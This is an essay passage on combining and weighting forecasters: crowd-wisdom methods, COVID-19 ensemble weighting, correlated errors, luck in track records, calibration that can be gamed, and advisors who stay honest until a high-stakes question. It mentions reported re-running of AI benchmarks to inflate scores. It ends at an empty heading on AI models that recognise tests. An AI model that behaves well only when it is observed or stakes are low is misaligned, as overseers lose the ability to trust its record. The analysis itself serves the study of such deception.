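It has done less well on future events, where nobody can already know the answer. Rutchick and colleagues tested it on American football games, the 2018 US elections and basketball games. The table shows the share of correct predictions, with statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight in the last column for comparison.

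| Events and forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| 216 football games, best students on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 election races, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| 110 election races, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
| 110 election races, best participants on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
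| 465 basketball games, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The method did worse than a majority vote among all the football students. It did slightly better among people who had shown their knowledge on a quiz, but the gains were only 2.5 football games (a tie counts as half), 3.5 election races and 6.5 basketball games, which could easily be luck. Lee and colleagues' earlier study of the 2017 football season also found that the method did worse than a majority vote, even among people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. The method is therefore a promising way to recover facts that a minority knows, but there is little evidence that it improves forecasts.

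### Weighting by predictions of others

In a related method, each person states a probability instead of voting, and predicts the average probability that others will give. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) weights each person in proportion to the gap between these two numbers. The reasoning is that someone who knows only what everybody knows will expect others to agree, while someone with additional information will expect to differ from them.

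Suppose one person says 90% and expects the others to average 40%, a gap of 50 points. Two more people each say 30% and expect the others to average 35%, a gap of 5 points. Weighting each answer by its gap gives (50 × 90% + 5 × 30% + 5 × 30%)/60 = 80%, compared with a simple average of 50%.

Martinie and colleagues tested this on 500 true-or-false statements from American school science, with 459 participants who each judged 100 of them. They extremized the method's result and compared it with several other methods, including the simple average with and without extremizing. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the method scored more than 6 points higher than either version of the average, which corresponds to a Brier score about 0.06 lower. It beat all the other methods at the four harder levels of difficulty but not at the easiest, where nearly everybody is an expert.

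The method produces a substantial gain without using past scores. But school science suits it well, because some people in the crowd have learned the answers and others haven't. The theory behind the method assumes that people start from the same beliefs and then receive separate pieces of information. The method also gives a high weight to someone who holds an eccentric belief for bad reasons and knows that it is unusual.

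### Scoring forecasters against their peers

If people have answered many questions whose outcomes are still unknown, an analyst can also score them by comparing their answers. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, compared five ways of doing this. One draws a substitute for each outcome from the other forecasters' answers. If the others give an event an average chance of 80%, the substitute has an 80% chance of being "yes". Substitutes are sometimes wrong, so the method estimates how often and corrects the scores.

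Suppose the substitute is wrong 20% of the time. A forecaster's score is then (0.8*b* − 0.2*c*)/0.6, where *b* is the Brier score if the substitute is right and *c* is the Brier score if it is wrong. For an event that will happen, someone who says 90% gets −0.257 when the substitute is "yes" and 1.077 when it is "no". The average is 0.8 × (−0.257) + 0.2 × 1.077 = 0.01, which is the Brier score the forecaster will get once the outcome is known. With enough questions, the method can therefore rank people before any outcome is known.

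Wang and colleagues used these scores to pick the top tenth of forecasters on each question, or the top ten if that was more, and combined their forecasts. Across 14 datasets, the combined forecasts were more consistently accurate than those from four existing methods, and the choice among the five scores made no significant difference. But in the seven datasets from forecasting tournaments, the majority was right on 86% to 96% of the yes-or-no questions, so other people's forecasts were a good substitute for the truth. In the other seven datasets, the majority was right on 58% to 76%.

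The method assumes that the questions are similar and that forecasters' errors are independent given the true answer. A new regime can break both assumptions. If the substitute is wrong 80% of the time but the method still assumes 20%, someone who correctly says 90% gets an expected score of 0.81, while someone who wrongly says 10% gets 0.01, where lower scores are better. Agreement between forecasters may not reveal the problem, because two independent forecasters agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions whether each is right 80% of the time or wrong 80% of the time.

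### When everyone shares one mistaken picture

All these methods assume that some advisors have relevant information and that it shows in their answers. In a new situation, perhaps nobody has that information.

Suppose a hundred housing analysts in 2005 had learned from the same two decades of prices. Each put the chance of a sharp nationwide fall at between 1% and 5%, and expected the others to average about 3%. All of them could be well calibrated on seed questions from those decades. But any weighted average of their forecasts would still be between 1% and 5%, whether the weights came from seed questions, predictions of others' forecasts or peer scores. Extremizing would lower the average further. In a yes-or-no vote, nobody would say "yes", so "yes" couldn't be the surprisingly popular answer.

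Goldman's criteria would not help much either. The analysts might have excellent credentials and no conflict of interest, and nobody in a debate among them would raise the objection that mattered. Their agreement should count for little, because they would have agreed whether or not a fall was coming. But the chooser would not realize this without knowing that they had all relied on the same two decades and suspecting that those decades were a poor guide.

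The methods differ if even one analyst sees the danger. Suppose one says 70% and expects the others to average 3%, while the other 99 all say 3% and expect an average of 4%. The simple average is 3.7%. Weighting by the gap between forecast and expectation raises it to 30%, which falls to about 11% after extremizing as strongly as Martinie and colleagues did. Peer scoring would probably exclude the dissenter for being so far from everyone else. But neither method could distinguish the dissenter from a crank who gave the same two numbers, so the chooser would still have to look at the dissenter's reasons.

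## Averaging advisors when they cannot be ranked

A chooser with several advisors and no good reason to prefer one can give them all equal weight. Equal weights often do as well as weights learned from past performance, even when there are plenty of past scores. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson named this the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004, because taking accuracy into account ought to produce better forecasts.

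### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Suppose that A and B both estimate a number, such as next month's inflation, and neither tends to be too high or too low. A's errors have a variance of 1 and B's a variance of 1.3, with a correlation of 0.6. The weight on A that makes the combined error smallest is

*w** = (*σ*_B² − *c*) / (*σ*_A² + *σ*_B² − 2*c*),

where *c* is the covariance of the two advisors' errors. Here *w** is 66%, which gives an error variance of 0.893. Equal weights give 0.917, and A alone gives 1. So even perfect knowledge of the best weight would improve on equal weights by less than 3%.

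In practice the chooser has to estimate *w** from past errors. Using a weight other than *w** increases the error variance by the square of the difference times the formula's denominator. Equal weights are off by 16 percentage points. If errors follow a bell curve, the estimated weight is typically off by more than that until the chooser has about 39 past outcomes. With only 12 outcomes, using the estimated weight gives an expected error variance of 0.98, hardly better than following A alone. With 39 outcomes, estimating the one weight needed for two advisors adds about 3% to the smallest possible error variance, while estimating the nine needed for ten advisors adds about 31%.

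*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) makes the same point about earlier research, in which the estimated "optimal" weight was often further from the true optimum than equal weights. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of work, reports that cruder weights, which ignore correlations and are inversely proportional to each advisor's past squared error, have generally done better than estimated "optimal" ones. This method would give A a weight of 57%.

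Part of the puzzle may come from how researchers test whether learned weights are better than equal ones. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) simulated pairs of forecasts for which the best weight was 25%. With fewer than 1,000 observations, a standard test detected the advantage of learned weights less than half the time. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that learned weights are useless. The paper's remedy is to fit the forecasting models and the weights together, which isn't possible when the advisors are other people.

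Learned weights sometimes clearly outperform equal weights. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), which includes forecasts of the first hard freeze of the season, equal weights did worse than most other methods. But these comparisons all assume that the future resembles the period from which the weights were learned.

Equal weights are optimal when all advisors have the same error variance and their errors have the same correlation for every pair. Few panels meet this condition. But someone who doesn't know which advisors a change will favor should expect them all to perform equally well, and *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) calls equal expected performance a plausible default under such uncertainty.

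### Two ways of combining COVID-19 forecasts

From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams and combined them for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The teams predicted each state's reported deaths, and later also cases, one to four weeks ahead. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) tested whether the hub should use the teams' track records when combining their forecasts.

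The untrained method took the median of all the forecasts. The trained method picked the ten models with the best scores over the last 12 weeks and gave each a weight proportional to exp(−*θ* × score), where a lower score is better. Every week, the software reset *θ* to the value that would have worked best over those 12 weeks and took the weighted median. This resembles exponential weights, except that it discards scores older than 12 weeks.

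While the researchers were developing these methods, up to April 2021, the trained method did better on average. They then stopped changing both methods and compared them on new forecasts from May 3, 2021 to March 14, 2022. The trained method again did better for deaths, but it did worse than the plain median for cases. So anyone who had chosen by track record would have picked the worse method for cases.

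The trained method ran into trouble in June 2021, when the team behind LNQ-ens1, which had forecast cases well, stopped contributing. Much of the weight moved to Karlen-pypm. In July, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the hub to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. But it kept predicting growth as the wave began to wane. The trained method was still increasing its weight because of its earlier success when its forecasts began to fail, and within a few weeks it had the worst score of all.

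The same pattern appeared with a different model, JHUAPL-Bucky, during the Omicron wave in January 2022. It was one of the few models to capture the rise, so its weight increased, and it then overshot near the peak.

Basing the weights on a shorter record would not have solved this, because a four-week forecast takes four weeks to score, and a wave can turn in that time. Ray and colleagues later calculated which weights would have been best each week. These favored the successful model at the start of a wave and shifted away from it near the peak. One week's best weights were only weakly related to the next week's. The models with the best recent records on cases were often just extending the current trend, which works well until the trend reverses, when a hospital most needs the forecast.

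Deaths were easier to predict because they follow cases. A model could use a fall in cases to predict that deaths would soon fall too, so some models, including Karlen-pypm, forecast deaths well throughout, and the trained method beat the plain median in nearly every week. Karlen-pypm's track record was therefore a good guide to its death forecasts but a misleading guide to its case forecasts over the same months.

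### Limiting any one model's weight

In January 2022 the researchers tried capping the weight of any single model. In a weighted median, a model with more than half the weight effectively determines the forecast alone. With a 30% cap, the forecast depends on at least one other model.

The researchers reran the past forecasts with caps on each model's weight from 10% to 100%. For cases, caps of around 20% or 30% greatly improved the average score, mostly in short periods near the peaks. For deaths, a cap of 30% or more made little difference, since the trained method rarely gave one model that much weight. A cap of 10%, which gives all ten models equal weight, did not help with either. The hub adopted a 30% cap. Because the researchers chose it after seeing the Delta wave, the improvement on past data probably overstates how much the cap would help in a new wave.

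In Europe, the same trained methods did worse than the plain median for both cases and deaths. Many teams covered only a few countries, so picking the ten best models overall left some countries with very few forecasts. A median of all available models avoided this problem.

### Results from later seasons

The CDC has since tested the trained approach, with the 30% cap, on influenza hospital admissions. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared six versions with the equally weighted median over three seasons. The table shows each version's error on national forecasts, where 1 means as good as that median and lower is better.

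| Trained version | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, last 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Median, last 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Median, last 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Mean, last 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mean, last 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Mean, last 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A trained version was best in each season, but no single version was best in all three. Someone who adopted each season's best version for the following season would have used the four-week median in 2023–24, since it had narrowly beaten the six-week median the season before, and the six-week median in 2024–25. Those choices did 11% and 8% worse than equal weights.

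Training does better in the results for individual states, where both two-week versions beat the equal median in all three seasons, by 2% to 13%. Frutos and colleagues still think the equal median may be the better choice until one trained version wins more consistently, and three seasons are too few to settle the question.

Plain combinations of forecasts have also performed well against single models. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, only 6 of 23 models beat a simple baseline in 2021–22, but the combined forecast ranked second that season and fifth the next. In *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026), a combination of European forecasts beat the individual models in most countries and weeks, though its ranges were too narrow.

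The benefit of averaging varies. In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) found that unweighted combinations predicted influenza admissions 58% better than single models did on average, but COVID-19 admissions only 2% better. Combined forecasts also still have difficulty with turning points. In *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026), CDC warned that the combined forecast may miss rapid changes and that its accuracy had dropped during such changes that season.

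### What theory can guarantee

With no track record, the chooser has only the forecasts. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) examines how well any rule can combine forecasts on a single question when the chooser doesn't know what evidence they rest on. It measures regret against someone who sees all the advisors' evidence and understands how it bears on the question, which is a stricter standard than the best single advisor, the benchmark in the theorems on expert advice.

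Without further assumptions, no way of combining forecasts is guaranteed to beat always saying 50%. Suppose two advisors each see the result of one coin toss, and the event happens only if the two results differ. One result alone doesn't help predict the event, so each advisor says 50%. Someone who saw both results would know the answer and get a Brier score of 0, but the chooser sees only two forecasts of 50% and can do no better than repeat them, for an expected score of 0.25.

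Assumptions about the evidence allow much better guarantees. If one advisor knows everything the other knows and more, but the chooser can't tell which, the best rule has a regret of at most 0.0225. The simple average can have a higher regret. For example, if one advisor knows nothing and says 50% while the other knows the answer and says 100%, the average is 75% and the regret is 0.0625. Following whichever advisor sounds more certain is riskier still, with a worst-case regret of at least 0.0714.

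Alternatively, the two advisors may start from the same probability and then see separate evidence. As with extremizing, the right combination depends on the starting point. Forecasts of 60% and 80% combine to 86% if both advisors started at 50%, but to 40% if both started at 90%, because each has then found evidence against the event. A chooser who doesn't know the starting probability can guess that it is the average of the two forecasts, here 70%, which gives a combined forecast of 72%. Arieli and colleagues prove that this guess keeps regret to at most 0.026.

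Adding more advisors doesn't make up for not knowing what probability they started from. Suppose half of a thousand independent advisors say an event has a 40% chance of happening and half say 60%. If they all started at 48%, we should expect 50% of them to say 40% if the event is going to happen, and 69% of them to say 40% if it isn't. An even split is therefore almost conclusive evidence that it will happen. If they all started at 52%, the same split is almost conclusive evidence that it won't. As the number of such advisors grows, the lowest regret that any rule can guarantee rises back to 0.25.

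Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, assume instead that advisors' information has diminishing returns, meaning roughly that each advisor adds less when the chooser already knows what the others know. The two coins break this assumption because the second is useful only to someone who has seen the first. The paper measures each rule by the share of the possible improvement over the starting estimate that it is guaranteed to capture. With two advisors, trusting one at random captures at least 50%, and averaging captures at least 71%. If the chooser knows the starting estimate, pushing the average further away from it raises the guarantee to 76%. With five advisors, the corresponding figures are 20%, 34% and 41%.

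Babichenko and Garber (2018), in *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments*, study advisors who always draw on the same sources. In a stable environment, a chooser can often learn from past outcomes the best way to combine their forecasts. If the environment keeps changing, no number of past outcomes is enough unless the chooser also knows the starting probability for each question. It therefore makes sense to ask advisors for their starting probabilities as well as their final ones, especially on a new question with no agreed base rate.

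### The limit set by shared errors

Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel, and shared errors don't. If *n* advisors have the same error variance and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average, as a fraction of one advisor's variance, is

(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

This comes from adding *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances and dividing by *n*². For ten advisors with a correlation of 0.6, the result is 0.64, so they are equivalent to 1/0.64, or about 1.6, independent advisors. The table gives the equivalent number for other panels.

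| Correlation | 2 advisors | 10 advisors | 100 advisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When advisors' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging a panel of any size reduces error no more than averaging 1.7 independent advisors would. If all the advisors are always too low by the same amount, averaging doesn't reduce that error.

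A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, found an average of about 0.60 among models of COVID-19 cases submitted to the US hub. The models fell into a few families, and correlations within a family were often above 0.95. Most teams used similar methods and the same public data. From April 2020 to November 2021, the hub's combination of 28 models of deaths had an error only 1% lower than the best single model's. That comparison is a little harsh, since nobody knew beforehand which model would be best. The combination's error was 24% lower than the median model's, which is close to the 22% that the formula implies for 28 models at a correlation of 0.6. (The correlations are for cases and the errors are for deaths, so the close match may be luck.)

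A new situation can sharply raise the correlation between advisors' errors. Suppose each of ten advisors makes an error with two parts, one from an assumption they all share and one of the advisor's own. In ordinary times the shared part has a variance of 1 and the individual part a variance of 4, so the correlation is 1/5, or 0.2. If the shared assumption fails and the variance of the shared part rises to 16, the correlation becomes 16/20, or 0.8. Each advisor's error variance rises from 5 to 20, a factor of four, while the error variance of their average rises from 1.4 to 16.4, a factor of nearly twelve. The average is still better than any one advisor, but its past record has become much more misleading than an individual advisor's.

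The chooser can't detect this from the advisors' answers, because how widely they differ depends only on the individual part, which hasn't changed. AI weather models trained on the same data are exposed to this problem, and so were the rating agencies. Novelty can also lower the correlation if advisors rely on different assumptions and only some of these fail. The answers then spread out, so the chooser at least knows that something is wrong.

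### Choosing a median, a mean or a varied panel

A median is safest when some answers may contain large mistakes. Teams in the COVID-19 hub occasionally submitted wildly wrong forecasts because of software errors or faulty data. After a spike in reported deaths in Ohio in February 2021, the forecasts differed by orders of magnitude. The median mostly avoided the severe errors that the equally weighted mean sometimes produced in such weeks.

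But taking the median also means ignoring a lone advisor who is right. If nine models predict 1,000 hospital admissions and one predicts 4,000, the median is 1,000 and the mean is 1,300. If the true number is 3,000, the mean is closer, though only slightly. But if the tenth forecast is a typing error of 400,000, the mean is 40,900. Removing outliers by hand is risky too, because in some weeks only one or two models correctly predicted exponential growth.

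The case for a mean is stronger when the answers are probabilities, because they can't go below 0% or above 100%, which limits how far one answer can move the mean. If nine advisors put the chance of a crash at 3% and one puts it at 70%, the median is 3% and the mean is 9.7%. Someone deciding whether to buy insurance may prefer the mean because it reflects some of the dissenter's warning.

Averaging the ends of advisors' ranges can produce a narrow range that none of them believes. If one advisor expects between 90 and 110 cases and another between 290 and 310, the result is 190 to 210. Averaging their probabilities instead keeps both original ranges as possible outcomes. Ray and colleagues note that forecasts combined this way become more uncertain when the individual forecasts disagree, which is usually what a chooser wants in an unfamiliar situation, although this method is more sensitive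 to extreme forecasts.

Changing who is on the panel often helps more than changing the formula. The average of the ten advisors with a correlation of 0.6 has 64% of one advisor's error variance. Adding an eleventh of the same kind reduces this only to 63.6%, but adding someone whose error variance is 50% larger and whose errors are unrelated to the others' reduces it to 54%. Dudley and Eisenberg therefore recommend rewarding models for what they add to the combination. They also recommend averaging similar models before combining the groups, so that a method doesn't dominate just because many teams use it.

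Correlations from ordinary times may not last, so it is better to choose a panel by its members' sources and assumptions than by their past errors alone. For the mortgage bonds, an analyst who read individual loan files would have added more than another model fitted to the same price history. The economists David Hendry and Michael Clements, cited in the review of forecast combinations, warn that after a sudden shift, a model that previously added nothing when combined with the best one may become the most accurate, while the former best model fails badly. Dudley and Eisenberg would still require each model to beat a simple baseline. That rule keeps out useless advisors, but because it tests them on past questions, it can also exclude the one advisor suited to the new conditions.

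## Track records that mislead through luck, selection or strategy

A long track record usually gives a good estimate of how accurate an advisor was under the old conditions, even if it doesn't show how accurate they will be under new ones. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, even about the old conditions, if the advisor was the luckiest of many or told the truth only because little was at stake. The person choosing the advisor may not find this out until a decision matters.

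### The best of many records

If 1,024 people each guess ten coin flips, we should expect one of them to get all ten right. That person still has only a 50% chance of guessing the eleventh flip correctly. Someone who saw only this record could easily mistake it for skill, since any one guesser has just a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right.

A dishonest publisher can produce a misleading track record on purpose. The publisher emails 1,024 people about a share price, telling half of them that it will rise next week and half that it will fall. Each week after that, the publisher emails only the people who got the correct prediction, again telling half of them that the price will rise and half that it will fall. After ten weeks, one person has seen ten correct predictions in a row and may pay a lot for the next one.

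Selection also makes advisors who do have some skill look better than they are. Suppose 100 advisors all have a true error rate of 30%, and each answers 100 questions. Through luck alone, the lowest measured error rate among them will be about 19%. It would be about 23% with only ten advisors, and about 26% with 100 advisors who each answered 1,000 questions.

The simplest correction is to test the chosen advisor again on questions that played no part in the choice. If there are none, the chooser can estimate how much of the spread between advisors is due to luck. Suppose the measured error rates of 100 advisors average 30%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points (a variance of 36). On 100 questions, luck alone produces a variance of about 21. Real differences account for the other 15, or 42% of the total, so the best estimate of each advisor's true error rate lies 42% of the way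 from the average to the advisor's measured rate. An advisor with a measured rate of 18% will probably err about 25% of the time.

Another option is to require a better record when there are more candidates. One guesser would get five in a row right by luck 3% of the time. To keep the risk that low with 1,024 guessers, the chooser has to require fifteen in a row. But the number of candidates is often unknown. The person who got ten correct emails doesn't know about the other 1,023 people, and nobody has counted the small firms that warned of a crash before Cornwall Capital was right about one. Testing an advisor on fresh questions still works when the number of candidates is unknown.

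Selection can also happen among repeated tests of a single advisor. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) describes "benchmaxxing", the practice of re-running an AI model's tests under different conditions to get the highest score. Some experts wondered whether OpenAI had done this with its model GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't show that it did. If the conditions make no real difference and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will on average be about 3 points too high. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the published details of one test omit the number of questions, so outsiders can't work out how much luck could have affected the score.

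An advisor picked for an unusually good score will usually do worse afterwards, even if nothing changes, because luck usually contributed to the score. If conditions do change, whoever chose the advisor may blame the new conditions for a drop that would have happened anyway. Testing the advisor on new questions of the old kind shows how much of the drop was due to luck.

### Calibration without knowledge

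Some records mislead because an advisor can pass a calibration test without knowing anything. Suppose it rains every other day. Foster and Hart (2023) compare a forecaster who says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one with a forecaster who always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) describes a third forecaster, who says 90% before rainy days and 10% before dry ones. This forecaster is poorly calibrated because it always rains after a 90% forecast, yet is far more useful than the one who always says 50%.

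The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a *refinement* part. For rain forecasts, the calibration part is the average squared gap between each forecast probability and how often it rained when that probability was forecast. The refinement part is the score the forecasts would get if someone replaced each one with that frequency.

| Forecasts | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
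|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, locate expertise in the refinement part of a forecaster's score. Someone using the forecasts can fix poor calibration by replacing each forecast with how often the event has followed that forecast so far, for example by reading "90%" as 100% if the event has always followed it. Such an adjustment can't add knowledge the forecaster lacks. It also relies on past frequencies, so it may be wrong when conditions change.

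In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can become calibrated in the long run, on any sequence of wet and dry days, by choosing forecasts partly at random. Unlike the forecaster who always says 50%, this one doesn't even need to know how often it rains. The randomness is necessary because an opponent who controlled the weather could defeat a predictable forecaster by making it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise.

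The proof treats forecasting as a game against this opponent. If the opponent had to announce a strategy first, including any randomness in it, the forecaster could calculate each day's chance of rain, round it to the nearest allowed number, and be nearly calibrated over many days. By the minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, who announces first in such a game makes no difference as long as both sides can randomize. So the forecaster also has a randomized strategy that works without knowledge of the opponent's.

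In one such strategy, the forecaster finds two neighboring forecasts, say 40% and 50%, where it has rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one, and picks between them at random. Rain then improves the higher forecast's record if the forecaster picked that one, or worsens the lower forecast's record if not. A dry day does the reverse. With the right odds of picking each forecast, these effects nearly cancel on average, whatever the weather.

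Stricter tests can catch some uninformed forecasts, but they don't generally solve the problem. Suppose the weather always alternates between two wet days and two dry ones. A constant 50% forecast of rain is calibrated on odd days and on even days, but fails on days that follow two dry ones, because it always rains then. However, Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni showing that someone who knows only the rules of a test can produce forecasts that are just as likely to pass as those of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, whatever happens. The theorem applies to any test that reaches a verdict in a finite time and is very likely to pass the forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can treat it as a random choice among possible tests, which is itself a test of this kind.

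*A nonmanipulable test* (2009) adds that many standard statistical tests share this weakness. The paper also constructs a test that avoids it, but that test requires the forecaster's whole method, including what it would have forecast after events that never happened, and a track record doesn't contain that information.

These theorems show that an ignorant forecaster could pass, but they don't show that many real forecasters do. Passing may also take enormous computation. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a simple test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers. Calibrated forecasts also have some value even when the forecaster is ignorant. Foster and Hart prove that someone who acts on them would not, in the long run, have done better by consistently responding to each forecast in some other way. Like the regret theorems, this long-run guarantee doesn't help with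 the first question after a change.

### What comparison adds

Comparing forecasters with each other is more informative than testing each one alone. Suppose one forecaster knows that it rains every other day and another always says 50%. Each correct forecast of 100% or 0% doubles the odds in favor of the first, so after ten days the odds have shifted by a factor of 1,024. (That would be weak evidence if the chooser had picked the first forecaster from 1,024 guessers.)

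*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a general result for two forecasters, only one of whom knows the true probabilities. Either a test comparing them identifies the informed forecaster, or their forecasts are so close that it hardly matters which one the chooser follows.

Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a version of the calibration test that sorts the days by both forecasters' answers. If it always rains on days when one says 100% and the other says 50%, the second has failed. When one forecaster is informed, that forecaster is certain to pass, and an ignorant one can pass only in rare cases, in a technical sense of "rare". But Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if none of the forecasters knows the truth, they can all produce false forecasts that pass, even without coordinating. Comparing forecasters therefore can't reveal that a whole panel is ignorant,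 which is the main worry in an unprecedented situation.

Someone choosing an advisor could also offer a contract instead of a test. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) studies contracts with payments that depend on the outcome. A real expert expects to learn more before forecasting, so the contract can be worth accepting for the expert but not for a charlatan.

### Advisors who are honest until it matters

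An advisor who knows the scoring method can also build a good record by taking risks that rarely cause losses. For example, a fund manager can earn steady profits by selling insurance against a market crash. If a crash has a 5% chance each year, a manager with no skill has a 60% chance of ten good years in a row. Even if a skilled manager were certain to have ten good years, this record would raise the odds that the manager is skilled by a factor of only 1.7. Comparing managers doesn't help if they all sell the same insurance, because they will all profit in the same years and lose in the same crash. Foster and Vohra note that managers can hide large risks this way for long periods, because common measures of performance assume that returns roughly follow a bell curve.

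Honesty can serve the same purpose. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the economist Joel Sobel analysed how people become credible by behaving reliably and when they benefit from exploiting that credibility. In the model, the chooser doesn't know whether the advisor is a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, whose interests oppose the chooser's. After each decision, the chooser learns whether the advice was true.

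Suppose a chooser will ask an advisor about nine matters worth $1,000 each and then one worth $100,000, and the advisor is an enemy who gains whatever the chooser loses. An enemy who lies about the first matter gains $1,000, but the chooser will never believe that enemy again. An enemy who tells the truth nine times gives up $9,000 and then gains $100,000 by lying once. The enemy therefore gives the same answers as a friend until the last question.

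If the chooser starts with a 5% suspicion that the advisor is an enemy, Bayes' rule gives the probability after nine true answers as

(0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.05.

If there is a 5% chance that an advisor is an enemy, and friends and enemies both always tell the truth on small matters, the chance is still 5% after ten thousand true answers. If enemies instead lied about 10% of small matters, 50 true answers would reduce it to 0.03%. A perfect record on small matters is therefore evidence only against the possibility that the advisor is an enemy who sometimes lies about them.

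A 5% chance that an advisor is an enemy does no harm while the stakes are low, because an enemy's advice is then as good as a friend's. On the large matter, there is a 5% chance that the advisor lies, so following the advice makes sense only if the possible loss is less than 19 times the possible gain. A perfect record doesn't change that limit, because an enemy would have the same record.

Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, had participants give advice over several rounds, one of which counted much more than the rest. About a quarter of the time, participants playing a hostile advisor told the truth until that key round and then lied. This tactic earned more than the other strategies they used, and most recipients who had seen no earlier lie weren't cautious in the key round. In the basic version, a fifth of the advisors were honest. If a quarter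 of the others used the tactic, a perfect record before the key round was about as likely to come from an advisor who was about to lie as from an honest one.

Deception is harder to detect when honest advisors also make mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992) extends Sobel's model to this case and finds that insiders can mislead a market repeatedly without anyone ever fully finding them out. Suppose an honest analyst is right 70% of the time, and a dishonest one with the same information reverses one prediction in five. The dishonest analyst is still right 62% of the time, and the difference takes about 140 predictions to reach two standard errors. If the reversed predictions are the ones with the most money at stake, clients can lose far more than an 8-point difference in accuracy suggests.

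Relying on reputation can also distort the advice of honest people. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) considers a client who suspects that a financial advisor may want to offload a risky asset. Recommending the asset lowers the client's trust even if it does well, because biased advisors recommend it more often. An honest advisor who expects to give more important advice later may therefore advise against the asset even when it is a good investment. If reputation matters enough to the advisor, the advice contains no information. The danger is greatest when the present question is small compared with later ones, so even an honest advisor's answers on small matters can be a poor guide to what the advisor knows.

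### How to make the record more informative

Sobel's problem is less serious if the record includes large matters as well as small ones. If an enemy would lie about half of all large matters, five true answers on such matters reduce a 5% suspicion that the advisor is an enemy to about 0.16%. Anyone keeping the record should therefore score large matters separately, because a thousand small questions would hide them in an overall average. But the record still can't rule out an enemy who is waiting to lie about something larger than anything so far.

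Raising the stakes gradually can help expose a hidden conflict of interest. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a relationship in which the person receiving advice may have a hidden bias. If the possible conflict is large, the best arrangement starts with small stakes and raises them at a rate that leaves a biased recipient indifferent between taking advantage now and waiting. Some biased recipients then reveal themselves early, so good behaviour becomes evidence of good motives. The same principle could apply to an advisor with hidden motives.

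Surprise audits work because the advisor cannot tell which questions are real. Suppose an enemy posing as an advisor would gain $100,000 by lying about a large matter but lose influence worth $60,000. If the enemy is certain the matter is real, lying pays. If more than 40% of apparently large matters are staged tests, on which a lie gains nothing, the expected gain falls below $60,000 and telling the truth pays better. This protects the chooser, but a deterred enemy will also have a perfect record, so the chooser still has reason to be suspicious and has to keep auditing.

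Evidence about motives can directly reduce the suspicion that an advisor is an enemy. Suppose 90% of friends but only 20% of enemies would agree to be paid only when the client profits. An advisor's agreement then lowers a 5% suspicion to about 1.2%. The client can get this evidence before asking for any advice, and it applies to large decisions as much as to small ones.

### AI models that recognize tests

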